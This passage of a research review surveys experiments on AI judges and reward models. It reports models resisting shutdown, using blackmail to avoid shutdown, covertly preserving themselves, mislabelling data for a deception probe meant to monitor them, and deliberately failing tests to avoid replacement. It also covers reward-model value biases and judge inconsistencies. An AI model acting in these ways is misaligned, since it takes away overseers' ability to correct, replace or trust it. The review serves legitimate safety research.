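Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs, so 100% compliance is still compatible with a resistance rate of roughly 3 in 1,000. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The instructions from Schlatter's group worked less well when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them, which helps explain the two groups' different conclusions. The models could still have a slight preference for staying on, but in this setting a clear instruction was enough to override any such preference.

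A commenter on the post objected that almost any task gives a model a reason to keep running, and that a model that works this out afresh each time may be as dangerous as one with a lasting drive to survive. One of the researchers replied that the first kind should be easier to control, because a sentence telling the model that shutdown takes priority can remove its reason to resist. They therefore disagree largely about whether developers can keep controlling models' goals through instructions as models become more capable.

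According to Kahn, later research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 also traced blackmail and similar efforts to avoid shutdown largely to the prompt, specifically to language that stressed the importance of achieving the original goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing. The researchers noted that businesses almost never use it in their prompts.

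Song told Kahn that her team's peer-preservation prompts contained no such emphasis. But the supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* shows that the default setup, carried over from the team's first study, included instructions to continue until there was nothing left to do and not to end the session before completing the task. These instructions make the contrast with the DeepMind finding less clear, but they don't explain why critics protected their peers, since completing the task faithfully would have led to the peer's shutdown.

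### Three explanations for the same behaviour

A model might resist a shutdown that interrupts a task because it is trying to finish the task, satisfy a grader it assumes is watching, or keep itself running. All three motives predict resistance, so researchers cannot tell them apart just by counting how often models resist.

Gemini may well have assumed that it was being graded. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had a model classify Gemini's reasoning, and found that in 33% of the runs where Gemini did not comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. An advance instruction reduced the number of failures, and 89% of those that remained included this reasoning. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player would probably assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

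Changing the situation makes the explanations predict different things. The table assumes that the grader rewards finished work unless the prompt says otherwise.

| Situation | Finishing the task | Satisfying a grader | Wanting to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | Resist | Resist | Resist |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Comply | Comply | Resist |
| Shutdown interrupts the task, but accepting it earns full marks | Resist | Comply | Resist |
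| The shutdown stops another program that the task needs | Resist | Resist | Comply |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that three models complied fully when shutdown came after the task, which is evidence against a strong wish to continue, at least in those models. This test is harder to run on a monitor because a monitor's job has no natural end. Any shutdown interrupts the job, so researchers would need to tell the monitor that another one is ready to take over.

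### When the agent's own fate changes its behaviour

In newer experiments, models' behaviour does sometimes depend on what will happen to them. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, accept retraining or report its own mistake. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

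This count includes resistance for any reason. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the self-preservation cases, or about one in ten of all episodes. In the other cases, they often cited the task or other people. Some cases were also ambiguous. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back to the person, which counted as delay even though it could be reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues also built matched pairs of scenarios in which the decision stayed the same but the harm fell on someone or something else. In one pair, an agent labelled transcripts as deceptive or honest to train a probe that detects deception. The agent mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of cases when the probe would later monitor the agent itself, compared with 7% when it would monitor a peer or a human employee.

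Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing an evaluator's self-interest. A general reluctance to help with monitoring would have affected both versions. But the experiment used only one pair of scenarios, and the agent faced closer monitoring rather than the loss of its role as a labeller.

In another comparison, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. This suggests that the consequences for the agents themselves affected their answers, although the scenario does not separate the effect of replacement from that of deletion.

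In other comparisons, however, concern for the work or for the people who depended on it could explain most of the resistance. Agents resisted a cost cut in 64% of episodes when it would remove an ordinary tool, and in 51% when it would remove the agent itself. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes.

Self-preservation blocked the intended outcome in 24% of episodes when the agent faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when it faced restriction. Cases in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% of episodes to 3%, while cases in which it cited the task stayed at 12%.

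Self-evaluations were particularly hard to check. Agents that had to assess themselves or advise on their own future acted covertly in 65% of the cases where they showed self-preservation. Checks of tool use alone caught only about a quarter of these cases, because an agent could submit a biased recommendation through the tool it was supposed to use.

### Judging whether to replace itself

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models as judges in their own case. Each of 1,000 scenarios compared the benchmark scores of a deployed system with those of a slightly better candidate. A model recommended whether to upgrade, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate. The measure is

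self-preservation rate = (scenarios where it favours keeping the old system as the deployed system, but replacing it as the candidate) / (all scenarios)

Thirteen of the 23 models argued for their assigned interest in both roles more than 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering had the highest, at 77.7%. A model that chose at random would have a rate of 25%, but it would also argue against its assigned interest in both roles 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that models almost never did this, so random choice cannot explain most of the effect.

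They also asked models to judge the same comparisons as a neutral outsider, which is closer to ordinary judging. In that role, models often kept the old system when the improvement was small, since switching has drawbacks. In the models with the highest rates of inconsistency, verdicts given as the candidate were much closer to the neutral ones than those given as the deployed system. This suggests the inconsistency came mainly from reluctance to be replaced.

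The models may still have been playing a role, since a prompt that says "you are the deployed system" can lead a model to argue for that system, as a lawyer would for a client. Telling Qwen3-30B to accept replacement also cut its rate from 76.6% to 32.1% in the standard version, and from 33.2% to 3.2% in the version trained to reason. Only the standard version shows much persistence on the fifth check.

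A low rate does not prove that a judge is fair either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real model names and benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, which looks more like favouritism towards its own model family than a general refusal to be replaced.

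### A direct test for a judge or monitor

None of these experiments involves telling an ordinary judge, grading someone else's work, that it will lose its role if it gives a particular verdict. One version of the peer-preservation setup comes close by warning evaluators that they will be retrained or replaced if they do not follow company policy or grade accurately. But the same prompt says that people will review their decisions, while the comparison prompt says that the company is not monitoring the evaluation and mentions no punishment. If the evaluator grades more honestly after the warning, either the threat or the review could be the reason. A judge trying to keep its job would also have no reason to distort its grades, because the threat is to replace judges that grade inaccurately.

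A direct test would make accuracy conflict with keeping the role. A judge could mark 100 answers, half of them correct according to an oracle label, under two prompts with opposite rules. One rule replaces the judge if it passes too few answers, and the other replaces it if it passes too many. In a second pair of prompts, the judge's verdicts on the same answers would determine whether a different judge keeps its role.

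Suppose the judge passes 58% of answers when being strict would get it replaced, and 46% when being lenient would get it replaced. Half the difference, 6 points, is the shift towards verdicts that let it keep its role. If the shift is 4 points when another judge's role is at stake, only 2 points are specific to the judge's own role. The other 4 could come from reluctance to see any judge replaced, or from treating the rule as a hint about which verdicts the company wants.

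The prompts should then vary whether replacement means the judge is shut down, retrained, or moved unchanged to other work. A shift that appears in all three versions would be consistent with the judge trying to keep its role, but one that appears only with shutdown would not.

If the test found no shift, researchers would still need to know whether it could have detected one. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. When asked whether it is alive, for example, such a model says that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Running the shutdown version with one of these models as the judge would show whether the test can detect a known preference.

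## Reading the values of a reward model

Researchers can ask a judge or an agent what it values, and its written reasoning sometimes reveals a motive. A reward model returns only a number for each answer, so researchers have to choose answers for it to score and infer what it favours from the results. A poor selection of answers could hide a preference or suggest one that does not exist.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question that calls for a value judgement, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method is known as exhaustive token search. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary and those built on Gemma have about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. The researchers then sorted the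 tokens by score and read the top and bottom of the list.

### The top and bottom of the list

They searched ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The ten included the two models from one developer, mentioned earlier, that favoured "Love" and "Freedom". The Gemma-based model favoured "Love" more strongly than the Llama-based model favoured "Freedom". The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25, so by the Bradley-Terry formula it would choose "freedom" over "LOVE" only 53% of the time. The Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" 4.56 and had no form of "freedom" in its top 20, so it would choose "LOVE" at least about two times in three.

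The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, because people wrote much of that data to discourage harmful text. A researcher who had chosen the test words in advance might not have found this.

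A reward model can give a word a high score without valuing it. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was. Some words, including "sonder", also scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever. Asking for both the best and the worst thing helps to catch these cases, since a word that the model values should rank high as the best and low as the worst.

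Comparing reward models with one another cannot reveal a leaning that they all share, so Christian and colleagues also compared the ten models with votes from 12,515 users of a website that asks people to rank things described on Wikipedia. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between pairs of models but only 0.29 between models and people. The voters ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. The voters were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also points to shared leanings, reporting that reward models match the opinions of largely the same social groups better than those of others.

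The 2025 search gave only weak evidence that the underlying language model affected how reward models ranked tokens. On its own, the choice of base model explained about 27% of the variation in rankings, but nearly all of this could also be explained by the reward models' leaderboard positions.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested the base model's influence using two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers agency (the pursuit of individual goals) and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". The other covers communion (relationships with other people) and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

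The study used ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Each scored the words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, and their wording varied, with "of all time" in place of "ever", for example. For each model and prompt, the researchers took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values) of 0.40 to 0.43, and the two groups' ranks overlapped a lot. If both sets of ranks follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random rank from the group that favours the words is higher than a random rank from the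 other group about 61% of the time.

The top ten tokens, which matter most when another model is trained to get high scores, show a similar pattern. On average, the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words in their top ten, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. So the Llama-based models favoured agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones.

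The pattern reversed with a prompt for the worst thing. Gemma-based models then ranked agency words higher than Llama-based models did, and Llama-based models ranked communion words higher. A general liking for certain words would have raised their rank under both prompts, so it cannot explain this result.

A second set of word lists, based on moral foundations theory, did less well on this test. With positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed with negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which looks more like a tendency to rank those words highly whatever the prompt than a value.

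Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones had 3 or 8 billion, so size could have contributed to the differences between these ten models. The smaller pair from one developer is closer in size, at 2 and 3 billion, and so are the models that Christian and colleagues later trained.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models they were built on should have them too. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the word lists, using the same 54 prompts. Llama again ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and both differences reversed for the negative prompts. This was true both of the versions trained to follow instructions and of those with only pretraining.

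To find the largest differences without choosing words in advance, the researchers treated the gap between two language models as if it were a reward model. This works because of how developers train a model against a reward. They want the trained model π to give answers y that score highly for a prompt x, but they also want it to stay close to the base model it started from. The usual objective is to maximise

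average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y|x) × log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x))

The KL term measures how far the model's answers have moved from the base model's, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best π, define a new distribution by raising the base probability of each answer according to its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x, y) and putting the result into the objective gives

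β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible trained model. Solving for the reward also gives the formula the researchers need:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Christian and colleagues use 1/β as the weight on the KL term, so their implicit reward should have 1/β in front of the logarithm, but they print β. This error does not affect which answers rank highest, because β is positive and only changes the scale. The version here uses β as the KL weight throughout, as does *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025).

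The formula applies to any two models that give some probability to the same answers. For example, we can treat Llama as if it were Gemma trained on a reward, and calculate that reward from the two models' probabilities. Nobody trained Llama this way, but the implicit reward shows which answers such training would have had to favour.

### Weighting the log ratio

The raw log ratio gives too much weight to answers that neither model would produce. Suppose a code fragment has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama. Its log ratio is log 1,000, or about 6.9. A word whose probability rises from 10% to 60% has a log ratio of only 1.8, although users would easily notice the difference.

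Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. For an answer with probability p under the first model and q under the second, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

MWLR = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, the average probability is 0.35 and log 6 is about 1.79, so the MWLR is about 0.63. For the scrap of code, it is about 0.000000003. A positive score means the second model gives the answer a higher probability than the first does, and swapping the models changes only the sign.

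The researchers first tested the measure on a preference they had created. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. The largest difference in Gemma's favour was a formatting habit. The pair of asterisks that begins bold type in markdown had the lowest score, at −0.51, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39.

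"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. These comparisons used only one question, so they provide stronger evidence about model families than about the range of values involved.

The results also suggest a simple explanation for the inherited leaning, which is that a reward model may score "freedom" highly partly because the word was a likely answer under its base model. This resembles the familiarity explanation for self-preference, except that here the answer's content is familiar as well as its wording. One-word answers make it hard to tell whether a reward model values freedom or favors the word "freedom" because it is probable.

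### How much preference data it takes to reduce the difference

To see whether training removes the inherited leaning, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical settings. They used either 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on it.

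With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". About a third of the way through training, the ranks settled and some of the gap remained.

| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
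|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Reduced |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remained |
| Gemma and Llama from an outside developer, with a different training method | More than 630,000 | Remained, and was large |

The amount of data made a difference, but its source made little. Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and the gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during training on the Skywork data.

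The last row does not show that 630,000 pairs are too few, because the outside developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and might preserve its values too. The researchers' own models might also have kept more of their base models' values than usual, because the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might have reduced the gap sooner.

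It is also unclear how strongly the training data opposed the inherited values. Bhatia and colleagues examined two other popular preference datasets and found that the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions on value questions and differed mostly in length, tone and style. If the data for these reward models was similar, most pairs gave no reason to rank freedom above love or the reverse, and the inherited leaning survived partly because nothing opposed it. A stricter test would be to train a Gemma-based reward model on pairs that consistently favour agency and count how many pairs it takes to reverse the ranks.

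### What the inherited values concern

The pretrained models differed before they were trained to score answers, so the values did not come from evaluating. The values are also fairly stable, keeping the same direction across many wordings and model sizes. This stability fits the definition of a preference better than most judge biases do, since many of those depend on how the prompt presents an answer.

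It is harder to call them errors, because there is no answer key for the greatest thing ever and so no way to tell whether the Gemma-based or the Llama-based models are closer to the right ranking. But the results do show that something other than the preference data influenced the scores, which is a problem for a developer who assumes that a reward model represents only the people who labelled the data.

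These values concern the content of an answer. A reward model that favours "freedom" should do so regardless of who wrote the word or how its score is used in training. The prompts did not mention the reward model, its developer or the use of its scores, so the results give no evidence that a reward model has preferences about its own role.

Researchers could look for such a stake with the same method, by having a reward model score "yes" and "no" as answers to whether a company should replace its reward model, and then to whether it should replace its spam filter. If "no" scored higher than "yes" only for the reward model, that would be worth investigating, though it might still reflect what raters liked in answers about AI.

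### Longer answers

In practice, reward models score whole paragraphs, where a word like "freedom" may appear in an argument for or against freedom. Researchers can't search every possible paragraph, since even two-token answers number in the billions. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string to raise or lower its score. For a Gemma-based reward model, the highest-scoring short answers the algorithm found included "LIFE" and "LOVE" surrounded by asterisks. Longer searches produced ungrammatical text that praised "authentic Love" or called the question subjective.

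These results are consistent with the one-word search. But the searches for short strings covered only one reward model, so they cannot show whether Gemma and Llama still differ on responses longer than one word. The algorithm also finds extreme strings that a trained model would be unlikely to write.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead had five reward models score 4,800 full answers to real users' requests. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more predictable each answer was to that model than to a panel of others. They then checked whether the reward models' scores rose or fell with this measure.

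The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 depending on the reward model, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Squared, they explain roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4 to 16% in the stronger cases. This is evidence that reward models' scores depend partly on how particular models write full answers. It does not isolate the effect of values, because an answer can be predictable for its style, its content or both.

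Another result in the same study suggests that the base model matters beyond one-word answers. The researchers compared two reward models with the same size and training pipeline, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. They tested each on questions where it had scored the correct option highest, this time adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The Llama-based model favoured the user's wrong suggestion 31% of the time and the Qwen-based one 24%. However, the two sets of questions were not identical, and agreeing with users is different from favouring agency or communion.

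*RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for what makes whole answers score highly and found mainly surface cues that make an answer seem more complete, professional or credible. These cues could hide a difference in values, or affect scores much more than it does. A direct test would have reward models score pairs of paragraphs of similar length and style, one arguing for independence and the other for closeness to other people.

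### Models trained against the scores

An inherited value matters most if it reaches the model that developers train with the reward. The formula for π* shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one reward model favours an answer about freedom over one about love by 0.2 points more than another reward model does. If developers train the same base model against each until it reaches π*, the odds of the freedom answer over the love answer will differ by a factor of exp(0.2 / β), which is about 7.4 when β = 0.1 and 1.2 when β = 1. Actual training may stop well before that optimum.

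Bhatia and colleagues found that training a model against a reward model often changes its values very little. They asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral. Models acquired most of their positions in the earlier stage of training, when they learn from example answers. Training against a reward model on a standard dataset then raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 5 percentage points for abortion, 11 for immigration and 20 for climate change. The researchers call these changes minimal, though 20 points is a sizable change.

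They also built a dataset in which the preferred answer either always supported a position or always opposed it. Training Llama 3 3B against a reward model then changed its support for immigration by no more than 2 points in either case. A smaller β allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts. But Bhatia and colleagues did not compare reward models with different bases, so they could not measure how much of an inherited difference reaches the trained model.

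In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models against the same Llama-based reward model, then asked them what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. Qwen still put more weight on being informative than Llama did. The two became similar in the balance of honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, so the shared reward may have had some influence. Overall, the starting model mattered more than the data or the training method. The test was multiple-choice, and the models were trained for only one pass through the data.

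A scoring model's preferences can also spread to the model it trains through text unrelated to those preferences. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained small student models using a judge's scores for the lists of numbers or invented syllables they wrote. The researchers had given the judge a preference for one animal, through its prompt or training. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, animals and setup, the student's preference moved towards that animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared in both combinations they tested.

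The changes were small. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically shifted by about 7%, and the animals that students actually named hardly changed. Judges that liked harsh or rude answers also influenced how some students described themselves, but changed their implied choices by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was larger or came from another model family. Because Kim and Choi planted the preferences and used the probability the judge gave to each list as the reward, the experiment shows that models could inherit values this way, but not that they do in practice.

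That route would matter most when the reward model and the trained model share a base. Fein and colleagues note that this pairing tends to improve training, which gives developers a reason to choose it. With a shared base, the KL term holds the trained model close to the base model's values, while the reward model may favour those same values. Using a different base for the reward model would remove the overlap but bring in another set of inherited values.

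None of these studies trained one model against two reward models that differed only in their base model. Such an experiment could use the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues have released, and compare the trained models' answers to open questions about work, family and independence. Repeating it with several values of β would show how much of the difference remains when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point.

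## Checking whether the tendency is stable

The reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept their different leanings across dozens of prompts. Few of the biases in judges have been tested this way, because many experiments use one prompt and run it once. A preference should stay the same when the prompt is rerun or reworded and when the options are reordered. It should also produce choices that do not contradict one another.

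### Measuring the noise first

The excess that Lukassen and colleagues calculate is the difference between two rates. The robustness rate, RR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when researchers add a cue, such as a fake citation. The consistency rate, CR, is the share that stay the same on a plain repetition. The excess is

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

The excess slightly understates the effect of the cue, because two reversals of the same verdict cancel out. In the earlier example, with 26 changes under the new framing and 10 on a repetition, the excess was 16, but the framing may have reversed 20 verdicts. Chance would have undone about 2 of those reversals and added about 8 others. In general, if the cue reverses a share q of verdicts and chance reverses a share r, the excess is E = q(1 − 2r). The correction may therefore miss a small bias in an erratic judge, but it should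 not make an unbiased judge look biased.

A small sample can still show an excess by luck. If the cue has no effect, the verdict on the altered prompt is equivalent to another rerun, so it shouldn't matter which verdict is labeled the repetition and which the altered one. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled these labels 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data gave an excess as large as the real one. They also called a result a bias only if the lower end of its margin of error exceeded 5 verdicts in 100. Without that rule, a judge that almost always repeats itself would look biased after a few changed verdicts.

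### Which cues moved the judges most

In the October 2026 comparison, the median judge from that year changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, averaged over twelve tests. One of the tests instead counts verdicts that did not change when the reasoning in the better answer became nonsense. The table gives the excess over chance for some of the cues.

| Cue | Five judges from 2026 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
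|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in one of the answers | 29 to 38 | 30 | 17 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 26 to 35 | 14 | 7 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 9 to 32 | 12 | 13 |
| Padding in the better answer | 10 to 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 1 to 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Answers in swapped order | 1 to 6 | 21 | 37 |
| Note about one assistant's identity, such as "refugee" | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 |

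The first four rows account for 75% to 87% of each 2026 judge's total. A judge with an average of 9.7 therefore ignores most cues and reacts strongly to a few.

For the tone test, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. In an angry solution to a problem about car prices, for example, the writer asks whether they really have to spell this out. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the 2026 judges voted for it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. They rarely voted for the worse answer to begin with, and giving it an emotional tone hardly changed that.

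Not all of these changes are clearly mistakes. The two answers in the tone test differed in clarity, and an angry rewrite may be less clear than the original. Some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict and others reversed almost none, which suggests that something in the particular text mattered. The citations were made up, and one credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about the last step in a young bird's development, which is a fair reason for a judge to trust the answer less.

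Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Six of them repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on a rerun, yet swapping the order of the answers changed 8% to 24%. A model can therefore repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still have a large bias. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts.

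### Swapping the order of the answers

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited eight judges in July 2026, comprising four Qwen3 models of different sizes and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to be tricky, swapping the order of the two answers reversed 32% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts and 12 to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. More accurate judges reversed fewer verdicts, with a correlation of −0.96 across the eight, but the latest MiniMax release still reversed 14.7%.

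These are raw rates, and part of them may be noise. In the October comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 15 of 100 verdicts when the answers swapped places, much like the MiniMax models. But it also changed about 9 of 100 when the answers were repeated in the same order, so the order accounted for only about 6. Yang and colleagues used a setting that makes outputs nearly repeatable, so their results should contain less noise.

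A reversal may also mean that the judge has no preference between the two answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car. It answered "A" in both orders, which looks like pure position bias. But it chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Always answering "A" may be how the model handles a tie when the prompt doesn't allow one. This would explain many reversals between equally good answers, but not those on LLMBar, where one answer is supposed to be better.

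### An earlier score in the prompt

A judge often sees an earlier score, for instance when a model revises a text until it passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, August 2026). Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Others also described the text as a revision and included the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from 0 to just under the pass mark of 4.

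Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the added information. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but less than 0.03 for two of the Llama models. For Claude, the share of passing scores fell by 22 percentage points.

The results only partly fit what psychologists call anchoring, in which a new score moves towards an earlier one. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without the added information and 4.36 with it, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation task, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. A warning to disregard earlier scores removed that link, but scores still dropped overall. Every earlier score was a fail, so the experiment cannot show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one.

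The effect extended to labels. In a system that checks marketing messages against rules, GPT-4.1 labelled 167 messages correctly when it saw no earlier label. When it was shown a wrong label, it switched to that label for 17 of them (10.2%). A few of those might have changed on a rerun without an earlier label, and the 10.2% is not adjusted for this. Across all 219 messages, agreement with the wrong label rose by 7.3 percentage points.

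The judges did not know that the earlier scores were random, so giving them some weight was not irrational. But a second score adds little if it partly repeats the first, so a developer who wants an independent check should not show the judge the first one.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Under transitivity, a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A careful judge can still break this rule, for example when it compares three answers about removing a wine stain and ranks them differently on each of three criteria.

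| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

If the judge picks whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce these verdicts, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in verdicts (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) on the everyday requests in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo produced cycles on 4 to 8% of requests, depending on which three models it compared, and most often when the three were similarly good. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced them on 21 to 23%, barely below the 25% expected from random verdicts, since two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles.

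Position bias caused some of the cycles, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced cycles where all three verdicts were the same in both orders. Changing the prompt helped little. A checklist made cycles slightly less common, but step-by-step reasoning made them more common even though it reduced position bias. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to clean judges' training data, also describes the gains from changing the prompt as limited.

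Cycles matter for leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the opponent in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. After averaging out order effects, they found no full cycles in the overall win rates, so the incoherence was mostly in individual verdicts.

### Fitting a utility function

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the chooser prefers more. Fitting one means finding the numbers that best predict a set of choices. If those numbers also predict choices left out of the fitting, the choices are coherent in the sense that a single ranking explains them.

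Mazeika and colleagues used a variant in which each option's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the gap is 0.5 and the chance of choosing x is about 69%. Because of the variances, choices can be somewhat inconsistent and still reflect one underlying ranking.

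Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and combined the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function also fit the preferences of more capable models better. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different option labels and several phrasings of the question. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

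This is some of the best evidence that models' choices can be stable, but it may not carry over to judging. Many of the 500 outcomes differ widely, which probably makes them easy to compare, whereas a judge often has to choose between answers of similar quality. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, produced cycles most often when the models it compared were similarly good. Averaging over both orders also turns order effects into indifference before anyone measures coherence.

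### Critics of the single utility function

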